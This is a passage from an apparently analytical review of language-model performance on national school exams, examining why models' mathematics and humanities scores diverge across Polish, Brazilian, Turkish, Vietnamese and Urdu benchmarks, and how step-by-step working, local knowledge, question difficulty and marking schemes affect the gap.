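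All eight models scored at or above the 94th centile of the candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro second with 96.2%, while the candidates averaged 44.1%. These results show that the models know enough history to pass a national exam, so the remaining argument is about where their errors fall.

Six of the eight models scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history, while the two best did about equally well on both. Grok 4, third overall, scored 97.6% on world history but 91.7% on Polish history, where it ranked behind GPT-5.4. The individual gaps are uncertain because there are only 109 short questions, split about equally between Polish and world history. If each answer were simply right or wrong, the 95% confidence interval for Grok 4's gap would run from about −3 to 14 points. As in INCLUDE, the questions on national history may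 also be harder.

The essays add little evidence because almost every model scored close to full marks. Some topics required the writer to argue against the proposition, but the models often agreed with it instead. GPT-5.4 did so in two thirds of its attempts at them. Essays that argued the wrong side still averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right one, so a high mark for a history essay is poor evidence that a model understood the question.

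Trzoss and colleagues also read the answers that scored zero and found two recurring mistakes. One occurs when a question asks which of several extracts from historical documents was written first. The models recognised the documents but compared the events described in them, without working out when each was written. This fails whenever a late chronicle describes an early event. On the hardest question in the set, from 2024, six of the eight models made this mistake in every attempt.

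The second mistake is to name the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period or order. It was especially common in questions about the Polish People's Republic, the communist state that lasted until 1989. Scores also varied most between models on the twentieth century, including the communist period, while almost all models did very well on antiquity. However, the three hardest questions don't all concern communism, and two of them ask for the order in which documents were written.

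Trzoss and colleagues describe the weakness as a failure to reason within a period rather than just about it. A model can reason about a period if it knows who governed, what happened and why historians think it mattered. Reasoning within the period means working from what people at the time could have known or intended. To date a document, for example, a candidate has to identify its author, place the author among other events and ignore anything that only became clear later. The candidate has to combine several facts, and a model may already know all of them.

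The Polish results support the local-knowledge view less than they first appear to. The researchers suggest that a lack of factual coverage is not the models' problem on the hardest questions. These questions take several dependent steps, much like a physics problem, but with dates and authors instead of equations. Local content and the number of steps may each lower the score, and the exam is too small to measure their effects separately. The errors don't simply track general difficulty, since the models did most consistently well on questions that combined a picture and a text, which human candidates struggled with most.

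### Why Portuguese may be a special case

Godoy's explanation for the high Brazilian scores depends on there being enough Portuguese in the training text. People who think local knowledge is the weaker side can accept this and point out that many other languages don't have enough. Urdu has more than 230 million speakers, but a model's performance depends on how much text its developers can collect. A shortage of Urdu text should hurt a model's performance less in physics, where English text can fill the gap, than in Urdu poetry, where it mostly can't.

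The Urdu results fit this explanation better if the shortage of training text is by topic as well as by language. English text covers Islam and the history and politics of Pakistan extensively, and the best models score above 90% on both. Tabassum and colleagues note that Urdu literature, with its classical poetry and rules of metre, overlaps little with training text dominated by English. The best models score lower on it than on any other humanities subject. The role of topic is inferred from the scores, since the researchers did not examine any model's training data.

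Romanou and colleagues could compare languages more directly because the developers of Aya-Expanse and Qwen2.5 say which languages they deliberately trained on. These models did best in those languages and worse in others that use the same scripts, where Aya-Expanse-32B scored 44.1% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.7%. In languages that didn't share a script with any of the deliberately trained ones, scores were often below chance.

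A score below chance can't come from ignorance alone, because a model that knew nothing could still guess. The models probably failed to give answers the scoring program could read. Even GPT-4o had this problem to some extent. When the researchers allowed it 512 tokens per answer instead of 50, its score rose by 17 points in Uzbek and 13 in Armenian, because in those languages it tended to explain the context before answering. Under the 50-token limit, a reader could easily have mistaken those lost points for a lack of knowledge about Uzbekistan or Armenia.

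If science carries over between languages and local knowledge doesn't, a model's score should drop more in history than in physics when it moves from Hindi to a language with fewer resources. In MILU, GPT-4o's science scores dropped about as much as its history score. It scored 12 points lower in history in Odia than in Hindi, 14 points lower in physics and 10 points lower in chemistry. Gemini-1.5-Pro's results are closer to the prediction, with a drop of 26 points in law and 9 in physics, but it also lost 19 points in chemistry. This is a weak test, because most Odia subjects have only about 100 questions and many of those are translations.

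Extra training in the language has not produced a clear benefit so far either. Tabassum and colleagues tested Qalb and Alif, two models of 8 billion parameters adapted to Urdu. Both scored below 32% in Urdu literature, while Ministral-3-8B, a general model of the same size, scored 39.4%. Verma and colleagues similarly found that most models adapted to a single Indian language did little better than chance. They suspect that the developers used too little text in each language. That explanation would be consistent with the argument about scarce text, but neither benchmark includes a model that could be used to test it.

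## The case that the mathematics gap came from models answering without working

The third explanation is that much of the gap came from the test format. Several of the early exam studies asked models to give the letter of their answer immediately. Sánchez Salido and colleagues told models to reply to the UNED questions with nothing else, Locatelli and colleagues took a single token as the answer to each ENEM question, and Godoy's reply format had no field for working. A student without scratch paper would probably also do worse in physics than in history. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when models can write out their steps and be small in models that do so by default.

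### Why a calculation needs written steps

A language model produces text one token at a time. It runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers for each new token, so it does roughly the same amount of computation whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard problem. Each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it, which limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it produces a token. The model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, which become part of the text it uses to produce later tokens.

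A mathematics question from the 2020 IME exam, which Godoy reprints, has several steps of this kind. A hundred angles, θ₁ to θ₁₀₀, form an arithmetic progression, meaning that each differs from the one before by the same amount. The 11th, 26th, 75th and 90th add up to π/4. The candidate has to find the sine of the sum of all hundred, and the options are −1, −√2/2, 0, √2/2 and 1. One solution goes as follows:

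1. Moving one place in from the start of the progression adds the common difference, and moving one place in from the end subtracts it. Any two angles whose positions add up to 101 therefore have the same sum as the first and the last.
2. Since 11 + 90 = 101 and 26 + 75 = 101, the four given angles make two such pairs. Together the pairs come to π/4, so θ₁ + θ₁₀₀ = π/8.
3. All hundred angles make 50 pairs, so their sum is 50 × π/8 = 25π/4.
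4. The sine repeats every 2π, and 25π/4 = 6π + π/4. The answer is sin(π/4), which is √2/2.

Each step needs the result of the one before, and a candidate who makes a mistake may still find their answer among the options. For example, taking π/4 as the sum of one pair instead of two pairs gives a total of 25π/2, whose sine is 1, which is one of the options.

Godoy compares this with a question from the 2019 FUVEST exam about *Heart, Head and Stomach*, a novel by the nineteenth-century Portuguese writer Camilo Castelo Branco. Each option lists several characteristics of the book, and the candidate has to choose the option where all of them are correct. This takes more than one fact, but a model that knows the novel can check each characteristic separately. Naming the book's author would take only one fact. Writing out steps helps much less with either kind of question.

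### Turkish school questions with and without steps

The clearest test on a native exam is *TurkishMMLU* (Yüksel, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), a set of 10,032 five-option questions from an online platform that Turkey's education ministry runs for pupils preparing for the university entrance exam. The questions cover nine school subjects, and none needs an image. The main experiments used a sample of 900 questions, 100 per subject.

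Every prompt began with five solved examples from the same subject. In one version the examples gave only the correct letter, and in the other they gave a full solution ending with the letter. The table shows percentage accuracy, first with letter-only examples and then with full solutions. The humanities column covers history, geography, philosophy, and religion and ethics.

| Model | Mathematics | Humanities and social sciences | Subject gap |
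|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 84.0 | 95.3 → 92.5 | 36.3 → 8.5 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 59.0 → 74.0 | 90.3 → 88.8 | 31.3 → 14.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 → 75.0 | 86.5 → 85.8 | 29.5 → 10.8 |
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 42.0 → 57.0 | 84.3 → 79.2 | 42.3 → 22.2 |
| Claude-3 Sonnet | 44.0 → 38.0 | 75.5 → 67.5 | 31.5 → 29.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.0 → 7.0 | 60.3 → 36.8 | 30.3 → 29.8 |

GPT-4o's gap shrank by about three quarters on the same 900 questions. Its knowledge of Turkish history and mathematics was the same in both runs, so most of the original 36-point gap can't have come from a difference in knowledge. Its score in the natural sciences also rose, from 75.3% to 86.3%, while its score in Turkish language and literature barely changed (82% to 81%). With only 100 mathematics questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point gain is wide, from about 13 to 37 points, but well above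 zero.

GPT-4o's first score wasn't a clean test of immediate answers, though. Yüksel and colleagues note that several closed models, including GPT-4o and all three Claude-3 models, often wrote out a solution even when the examples contained only letters. If GPT-4o was already working through some of the problems, its score without any working might have been below 59%, and the benefit of written steps would be larger than 25 points. But the researchers had to use hand-made patterns to extract the letters from these unexpected solutions, and any they missed would have lowered the first score for a reason unrelated to mathematics.

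Llama-3-70B gives a cleaner comparison because the program in the first run compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model could not write out any working. Its gain of 15 points in mathematics is smaller, and its remaining gap of 22 points is much larger. About 5 points of the reduction in the gap came from a drop in its humanities score, not from better mathematics.

Every model that averaged below 60% with letter-only examples scored lower with worked examples, except GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Yüksel and colleagues suspect that the models that declined have limited ability to write and reason in Turkish. Llama-3-8B scored 7% in mathematics, far below the 20% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to finish with a readable answer.

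Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 25.0% with letter-only examples because it tried to solve the five examples as well as the test question, and ran out of space before reaching the test question. Its rise to 70.1% is therefore a misleading measure of how much working through a question helps.

Yüksel and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty, using the share of the platform's users who answered each one correctly. The easy group contains the 30% with the highest success rates, above roughly 41%, and the hard group the 30% with the lowest, below roughly 28%. With worked examples, GPT-4o scored 96.1% on easy questions and 88.0% on medium ones, and still scored 80.1% on hard ones. Llama-3-70B's score fell further, from 79.2% on easy questions to 56.0% on hard ones.

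How hard students find a question only weakly predicts whether a model will miss it. The correlation between students' success rates and whether GPT-4o was right is 0.21, so success rates account for 4% to 5% of the variation in its results. A question's grade level had no significant effect on any model. Yüksel and colleagues don't break down the difficulty results by subject, so these figures can't show how much of the remaining mathematics gap comes from harder questions.

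### Where written steps help

Turkish mathematics fits a more general pattern in which a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three research conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, with 1,218 comparisons in total. On average, a chain of thought added 14.2 percentage points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols or following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

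Published experiments might over-represent tasks where the method works, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own, with 14 models on 20 English datasets. The largest gains were again in mathematics, up to 66.9 points on a set of school word problems and up to 41.6 on a set of competition problems. The models gained little or nothing on questions about common sense and reading comprehension, although many of these questions require some reasoning.

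Sprague and colleagues' results on MMLU bear most directly on the subject gap, because MMLU mixes subjects as the national exams do. They separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. As much as 95% of the total gain from a chain of thought came from the questions with an equals sign. On the rest, accuracy was almost identical with and without written steps. The equals sign is a crude marker, since it depends partly on what the model wrote, but it identifies calculation better than a subject label could. For example, it separates a chemistry question about a compound's mass from one about its name.

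Sprague and colleagues then divided problem-solving into planning and execution. In the IME problem, planning means noticing that the four angles form two pairs, and execution means getting from there to 25π/4 and its sine. The researchers found that a chain of thought mainly improves execution. Models did even better when they wrote the plan as a formal program and passed it to a separate solver, so they were still making execution errors when they worked through the steps themselves. Miranda and colleagues had seen the same kind of error in the Mexican admission exams.

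One result from Sprague and colleagues limits the theory. A chain of thought brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require a model to find one fact and use it to look for another, although these steps depend on each other just as those in a calculation do. Dependent steps alone may therefore not explain why mathematics benefits so much. It may matter that each step in a calculation follows a rule exactly, whereas a step in a chain of facts still relies on the model retrieving the next fact. Romanou and colleagues' results on INCLUDE are consistent with this, since GPT-4o's small gains from a chain of thought were concentrated in professional and science exams. These results suggest that written steps would help less with a question about the order of Polish historical documents than with one about gas volumes, even if both take four steps.

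### Room to write and training to use it

A second Turkish result fits this explanation much less well. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova et al., 2025) tested models on native school questions in eight Turkic languages. Its Turkish questions came from TurkishMMLU and were cut to four options. With examples that showed only the answer letter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77% in Turkish mathematics and 91% in history. With worked examples, its mathematics score stayed at 77% and its history score rose to 93%, so the gap grew slightly. Turkish language and literature gained the most, rising 11 points to 87%.

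Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been writing out solutions in both runs, as the Claude-3 models did in the study by Yüksel and colleagues. That would explain why worked examples added nothing, but it would also mean that the model trailed by 14 points or more even when it wrote out its solutions. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also have cut off some longer solutions.

The changes in the other languages are erratic. In Uzbek, worked examples raised the mathematics score by 9 points and lowered the language and literature score by 10. Mathematics scores fell by 2 points in Azerbaijani and 1 point in Kazakh. Each figure is based on 100 questions. Averaged over the four languages with worked examples, mathematics and the native language gained about the same (1.5 and 1.75 points). Isbarov and colleagues attribute the occasional losses to answers in the wrong format.

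The TUMLU scores also give some support to the view that models are weaker in local knowledge than in quantitative reasoning. With letter-only examples, native language and literature was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst or joint worst subject in five of the eight languages, while mathematics came last only in Crimean Tatar. Even a complete explanation of the mathematics gap would not explain this weakness in language and literature.

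How much a model gains from writing out its working seems to depend on its training. Yüksel and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3-70B, the base model and one that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. With examples that gave only the answer letter, they scored similarly in mathematics, at 37% and 42%. With worked examples, the base model fell to 34% while the instruction-tuned version rose to 57%. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the 23-point difference probably comes from the later training, though with only 100 questions the difference could be as small as 10 points.

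Godoy's Brazilian results are less informative on this point than they look. Changing the prompt moved no model's accuracy by as much as 2 points, but the step-by-step prompt gave the models no room to write out the steps. The reasoning models nearly closed the gap under the same prompts, so it clearly helped more to use a model trained to reason than to ask for reasoning in the prompt. However, the reasoning models also had room to work before replying, and the results don't show how much of the improvement came from that and how much from the training.

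BLUEX v2 suggests that letting models write out their working isn't enough to close the mathematics gap. All the models there could write full answers, yet Llama-3.1-8B still had a far larger gap than Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size. The third reading is therefore more convincing in a modified form, in which answering immediately hid much of what the stronger models of 2024 could already do, and later training made written steps far more reliable.

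Newer models create the opposite problem, because asking for only a letter no longer guarantees an immediate answer. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) gave five models 12,000 Turkish questions and told them to reply with one letter and no explanation. Four open models from the Gemma and Qwen families produced between 1.0 and 1.2 tokens per question, so they wrote almost nothing besides the letter. GPT-6 Astra also returned a letter, but it reasoned first on 46.1% of the questions, even though Bayram had set its reasoning effort to low. A table that listed all five under "direct answers" would compare four models that answered immediately with one that reasoned first almost half the time.

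GPT-6 Astra was right on 96.2% of the questions it answered without reasoning and 64.1% of those it reasoned about. The model chose when to reason and probably did so on questions that were hard for it, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning lowered its accuracy. Many of those questions were also ambiguous, because Bayram had expanded each question from five options to ten by borrowing wrong answers from other questions, and some of the borrowed answers turned out to be defensible. On an overlapping set of 6,200 questions with the original five options, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.35%.

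Bayram also ran ten small and medium-sized open models on 100 questions with thinking switched on and off. Seven did better with it on, by 3 to 11 points, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Three of the smallest models each failed to answer 48 to 80 of the questions because they reached the 4,096-token limit first. The topics were mainly subjects such as tourism, banking, religion and social work, where Sprague and colleagues' results suggest that thinking would help little anyway.

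### Vietnam's exam since 2025

The best recent evidence comes from Vietnam, where the 2023 results were mixed. The country changed the format of its high-school graduation exam in 2025. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the official papers from 2025 and 2026. The 632 questions cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, history, geography, economics and law, English, informatics, and two kinds of technology, but not literature. The models saw the figures as well as the text, so unlike most of the benchmarks so far, this one keeps the mathematics questions that depend on a diagram.

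The new format gives less than proportional credit for partly correct answers to one type of question. A paper can contain three kinds:

- Four-option questions are worth 0.25 points each.
- True-or-false questions have four statements, and the mark depends on how many the candidate judges correctly. One correct judgement earns 0.10 points, two earn 0.25, three earn 0.50 and all four earn 1.00.
- Short-answer questions have no options at all.

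Mathematics has twelve four-option questions, four sets of statements and six short answers, worth 10 points in total. Blind guessing earns just under 2 points on average, less than in any other subject.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each earned 97.0% of available marks. On the eighteen complete exams they averaged 9.67 and 9.64 out of 10, with full marks on eight exams each. Nguyen and colleagues don't list these two models' marks by subject, but they give some for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that earned 93.8% overall. It scored a perfect 10 in mathematics in 2025, which put it above 99.95% of the 1.13 million candidates. Its lowest ranking on any exam was in history the same year, above 77% of candidates. It lost marks in history but none in mathematics, so its subject gap on those two papers was negative.

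Students averaged 4.78 in mathematics, the lowest mean of all the exams in the collection, and 6.52 in history, so an easy paper doesn't explain Qwen3.5-27B's strong result in mathematics. Across the eighteen exams, the order of difficulty for students had no detectable relation to the order for Qwen3.5-27B (a rank correlation of 0.04, where 1 means the same order). The order for GPT-5.5 was nearly the same as for Qwen3.5-27B (0.86), so mathematics was probably among GPT-5.5's best subjects too.

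When Dao and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the 2019 to 2023 exams, it averaged 58.8% in mathematics. The old and new papers differ too much for an exact comparison, but the old mathematics papers were entirely multiple choice, so guessing would, if anything, have earned more marks on them. The 2025 papers had been public for over a year when Nguyen and colleagues published their results, and models may have seen them in training. The researchers checked whether models did worse than expected on the 2026 papers, which came out on 19 June 2026, and found no significant drop. They don't claim that this null result rules out leaked answers.

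The weaker models still have trouble when they must produce their own answer. The table shows the percentage of marks or questions.

| Model | All marks | Four-option questions correct | Short answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.8 | 97.3 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.7 | 96.5 | 85.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9 | 93.4 | 56.7 |
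| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.3 | 83.8 | 18.3 |

Guessing explains only a little of the drop in the last two rows. After correction for chance, InternVL3.5-8B's score on four-option questions would still be about 78%. The short answers come from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and geography, so most of them probably require a calculation. However, the researchers don't separate the subjects here. With only 60 short answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's score has a standard error of about 6 points.

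School exams are now a poor measure of the strongest models' limits in mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues think the total mark has little use left for measuring models as strong as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. A general inability to do multi-step mathematics no longer plausibly explains why a leading model loses mathematics marks on a school exam in another language.

### Which models still show a gap

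A large gap remains in small models and older conventional ones, particularly when they must answer immediately. Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest recent example. The evidence for leading models is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse in mathematics than in history on the Brazilian written exams, while Qwen3.5-27B did better in mathematics than in history on the Vietnamese ones.

The Urdu results show that an immediate answer doesn't always produce a gap either. Tabassum and colleagues gave the models no room to write out steps in the reply, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash got nearly every mathematics question right. Some of the newer models may have reasoned before replying, as GPT-6 Astra did in Turkish. But Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, probably didn't, and it did about as well in mathematics as in Pakistan studies. Many of the short Urdu questions probably need only one or two steps, which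 a model can complete without writing them down. Four or five steps, as in the IME problem, are harder to complete that way.

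## Whether the mathematics questions are simply harder

Even a model that can write out its steps may score lower in mathematics than in history because the mathematics paper is harder. The subject gap is calculated as if the two papers were equally difficult, but exam boards rarely make them so. One way to check is to compare the model's scores with those of the people who sat the exam. Brazil's ENEM is well suited to this because the government publishes every candidate's anonymized answers.

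### Three models on the 2022 ENEM

Locatelli and colleagues gave the 2022 exam to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a Brazilian model trained on Portuguese text. They used the version for candidates with impaired vision, which describes every image in words. It has 184 valid questions, each with five options: 50 in languages, 45 in humanities, 45 in natural sciences and 44 in mathematics. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not work anything out first. Their scores, in per cent, were:

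| Model | Languages | Humanities | Natural sciences | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 87 | 58 | 29 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 93 | 71 | 23 |
| MariTalk | 82 | 95 | 72 | 29 |

All three models scored below 33% in mathematics, where blind guessing would earn 20%. GPT-4's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so it can't be distinguished from guessing. Its 70-point gap between subjects is far larger than any in the Brazilian results from 2025 and 2026.

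The researchers point out that Brazilian students also do worse in mathematics and natural sciences than in other subjects, but they doubt that difficulty for humans is the main reason for the models' low scores. They think the structure of the questions matters more, because most mathematics and science questions take several steps, while the other two sections mainly test general knowledge and interpretation.

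The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether the models answer like rich or poor students. For each candidate, they calculated the average probability that a model gave to the answers the candidate had chosen. For GPT-3.5, the candidate's accuracy alone explained 89% of the variation in this average, and adding social status explained no more. The models resemble wealthier candidates mostly because wealthier candidates get more questions right. The researchers also had each model write 100 essays but had no examiners to mark them, so the models' performance on essays can't be compared with their mathematics scores.

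### What the candidates' results change

Locatelli and colleagues divide the candidates into eight groups by family wealth and parents' education. They describe their student table as the average percentage of correct answers, but the scores don't look like averages. All 32 subject scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers, with the percentage rounded down to two decimals. Averages over many thousands of candidates would almost never all fall on whole numbers.

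The languages section gives a further clue. It contains 50 questions, but each candidate answers only 45 of them, because five are in English and five in Spanish and candidates choose one language. The published scores fit whole numbers out of 50, and some of them, such as 70%, fit no whole number out of 45. The table must therefore count questions rather than average over candidates. Most likely, it counts the questions on which a group's most common answer was the right one. Here are the counts this implies:

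| Group | Languages (of 50) | Humanities (of 45) | Natural sciences (of 45) | Mathematics (of 44) | Humanities lead over mathematics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (poorest) | 34 | 30 | 11 | 12 | 39 |
| II | 35 | 30 | 12 | 14 | 35 |
| III | 38 | 33 | 13 | 17 | 35 |
| IV | 40 | 33 | 13 | 18 | 32 |
| V | 40 | 33 | 15 | 19 | 30 |
| VI | 43 | 37 | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| VII | 44 | 39 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
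| VIII (wealthiest) | 45 | 40 | 27 | 30 | 21 |

A count of this kind can differ widely from the average score. If 35% of a group choose the right option and the rest split evenly among the other four, the group gets full credit for a question that most of its members got wrong. The counts are still reasonably comparable with the models' results, since a model's answer is also its most probable option, but they are a poor guide to how a typical candidate does. Godoy took his student baseline from the same data, so if he used these figures, the baseline is probably too high. The only shortfall he reports, GPT-4.1 Nano's in mathematics, might then disappear if the model were compared with the students' true average.

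The candidates also scored higher in humanities than in mathematics, but their gap was much smaller than GPT-4's. GPT-4 scored 70 points higher in humanities, compared with 39 points for the poorest group of candidates and 21 for the wealthiest. GPT-4's gap was therefore 31 points larger than the poorest group's and 49 points larger than the wealthiest group's. By this measure, the difficulty of the papers accounts for between 30% and 56% of GPT-4's gap, depending on the comparison group.

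The natural sciences results are stronger evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Every group of candidates did worse in natural sciences than in mathematics, but all three models scored at least 29 points higher in natural sciences. GPT-4 and MariTalk beat the wealthiest group in that section, while GPT-4 fell below the poorest group in mathematics. Something about the mathematics questions was much harder for these models than for people, and the one-token limit is the most obvious possible cause.

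Results from later models support this. Godoy found that the reasoning model O3 scored 100% in languages and at least 94% in every other area of the 2024 ENEM, including mathematics. The mathematics section has the same basic format in both years, so a typical ENEM mathematics paper is not too hard for a language model that can work through it.

Official ENEM marks would be a misleading way to make the same comparison. The exam board calculates them with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version it uses, the probability that a candidate answers a question correctly is

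P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The value of a sets how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger candidates, and c is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses the right answer. According to *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023), the scale has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. A mark of 500 therefore shows a candidate's position relative to others, not the share of questions answered correctly.

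Soares, a researcher at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora, reports that candidates in 2023 averaged only 15 right answers out of 45 in mathematics, when blind guessing would give nine. Yet *Enem 2023* (2024), a presentation of the official results, gives a higher average mark in mathematics (534.9) than in humanities (522.0), languages (516.2) or natural sciences (497.4). Anyone who compared a model's percentage with these marks could easily conclude that mathematics was the easiest section.

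Even correct figures for human difficulty have limited use, because models often struggle with different questions than people do, as the results from TurkishMMLU and the Vietnamese exams showed.

### Sorting the questions by what they require

A more useful comparison sorts questions by whether their content is local or shared, and by whether they require only recall or several dependent steps. No major exam benchmark labels its questions in both ways, so the table below places each group where most of its questions probably belong, based on sample questions and the researchers' descriptions.

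| | Recall, or reading a supplied text | Several dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Urdu literature and Pakistan studies in UrduMMLU; cultural questions in INCLUDE | MultiNRC; inheritance cases in MAWARITH; Polish questions about the order of documents |
| **Shared** | Many ENEM humanities questions; most UrduMMLU science; biochemistry at UNED | Mathematics in ENEM, IME, TurkishMMLU and the Vietnamese exam; psychometrics in UrduMMLU |

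ENEM humanities questions are in the shared row because many of them test interpretation. For example, a model can answer the question about the stateless sisters without knowing anything about Brazil.

The science questions in UrduMMLU seem to test recall more than calculation. Tabassum and colleagues report that these questions average 46 characters without the answer options, compared with 42 for humanities. The correct answers average eight characters. A short question can require a long calculation, but it usually has to supply several values, and 46 characters leave little room for them.

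The sample questions also mostly require recall. A chemistry question asks which product of fractional distillation serves as jet fuel (kerosene). A mathematics question asks what the number of rows and columns in a matrix indicates, which tests a definition. The researchers printed these questions to illustrate unreadable answers from weak models, so the questions may not be typical.

A comparison with a second Urdu benchmark provides better evidence. MMLU-ProX is a translation of a harder version of MMLU that contains more reasoning questions. Tabassum and colleagues cut its questions to four options and gave them to some of the same models. Here are the scores of three models, in per cent, with the UrduMMLU score first:

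| Subject | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 93.6 / 68.3 | 88.9 / 61.2 | 96.9 / 96.9 |
| Physics | 95.7 / 80.0 | 94.8 / 79.2 | 96.9 / 89.0 |
| Biology | 94.0 / 91.7 | 88.8 / 92.4 | 95.9 / 93.4 |

Gemma-4-31B scored 25 points lower in mathematics on the translated questions than on the native ones, though both sets are in Urdu. In biology, which involves less calculation, the difference was only about 2 points. The third model reasoned before it answered and did equally well on both sets of mathematics questions. These results would make sense if the translated mathematics questions need working and most of the native ones don't. The researchers warn that the questions aren't matched and the two sets also differ in curriculum and difficulty.

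One subject in UrduMMLU, psychometrics, has aptitude puzzles that clearly take several steps to solve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 40.0% on it, about 29 points below its humanities score. Its science score was about 29 points above its humanities score, so whether the model does better or worse on quantitative questions than on humanities depends on the quantitative subject chosen. Some of the low psychometrics score may come from aptitude questions that have more than one defensible answer.

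The same model can therefore produce the opposite results seen in Brazil and Pakistan. Suppose a model answers 95% of shared recall questions, 70% of local recall questions and 60% of multi-step questions correctly. On one exam, the humanities section has 80% shared and 20% local recall questions, and the mathematics section has only multi-step questions. The model scores 90% in humanities and 60% in mathematics, a gap of 30 points. On a second exam, the humanities section has only local recall questions, and the science section has 90% shared recall and 10% multi-step questions. The model scores 70% in humanities and 91.5% in science, a gap of −21.5 points.

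These percentages are invented, and real scores vary more within each cell, as the difference between Pakistan studies and Urdu literature shows. But the example illustrates that a gap can reverse even if the model stays the same. A Brazilian result can't refute a Pakistani one unless the two exams test the same kinds of knowledge and working.

### Questions that need local knowledge and several steps

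Few exams have many questions that are both local and long, so most results show little about how the two difficulties combine. Fabbri and colleagues built the MultiNRC benchmark to test this combination. It has 319 questions about culture and traditions, 261 about mathematics with a local element, 217 about features of the language and 258 riddles or puns. They excluded purely factual questions from the cultural group and pure arithmetic from the mathematical one.

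One of the French questions is about a house sold *en viager*, meaning the buyer pays a lump sum and then a monthly amount until the seller dies. The lump sum is €90,000 and the monthly payment is €500. The house is worth €150,000 in 2025 and gains 1% a year. The seller, who still lives there, was born in the year of the sixth Cannes Film Festival. The task is to find the seller's age when the purchase becomes a bad deal for the buyer.

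1. The sixth festival took place in 1953, so the seller turns 72 in 2025.
2. After n years the buyer has paid 90,000 + 6,000n euros, while the house is worth 150,000 × 1.01ⁿ.
3. After 13 years the buyer has paid €168,000 for a house worth about €170,700. After 14 years the payments reach €174,000 and the house is worth about €172,400.
4. The purchase becomes a bad deal after 14 years, when the seller is 86.

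A model can fail these questions because it doesn't know the date of a festival, misunderstands a contract or makes an error in the calculation. Fabbri and colleagues give examples of both knowledge and arithmetic mistakes. O3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered a question about a Galician wine harvest incorrectly because they used the wrong value for an old unit of length. On a Chinese question about the time between two festivals, O3 found the right year and both dates but miscounted the days by one.

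In the 2025 tests, the best model, o3-pro, answered 49.0% of the questions correctly. The fourteen models averaged 23.3% on the mathematics questions and 31.1% on the cultural ones. When native speakers translated the questions into English, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points in mathematics but hardly changed on culture. The researchers conclude from their case studies that models often found the local facts needed for the mathematics questions more easily in English. Some of the mathematics errors may therefore have come from missing facts rather than faulty calculation.

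These scores can't be compared directly with those on ordinary exams. Fabbri and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five leading models got it wrong, so the benchmark was bound to look difficult. The filter also makes the categories hard to compare with each other. If models found ordinary cultural questions easy, the question writers would have had to write harder ones until enough models failed.

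Newer models score substantially higher. The best score on Fabbri and colleagues' public leaderboard is now 65.2%, and eight models score higher than o3-pro. The leaderboard gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from better local knowledge, better calculation or both. But the best model listed still gets about a third of these questions wrong, even though the strongest models now do well on school mathematics exams.

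### Marking, figures and answer keys

Partial credit tends to favour the humanities. Suppose an essay and a derivation each have three marks, and a model has an 80% chance of earning each mark, provided that in the derivation the earlier steps are right. If the marks in the essay are independent, the model earns 80% of them on average. In the derivation, each step depends on the one before, so the chances of earning the three marks are 80%, 64% and about 51%. The average score is 65%, or 51% if only the final answer counts. The marking therefore produces a gap of 15 to 29 percentage points, even though the model is equally reliable at each step.

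In BLUEX v2 the effect probably lies nearer the lower end, because a derivation can earn some points even if it later goes wrong. Multiple-choice exams avoid the unequal treatment of essays and derivations. *Sabiá-2* (2024), a report on an earlier family of Brazilian models, used only the multiple-choice questions from its exams for this part of the evaluation, partly to avoid subjective marking. However, in this format a model that makes a mistake in the last line of a calculation loses the whole mark.

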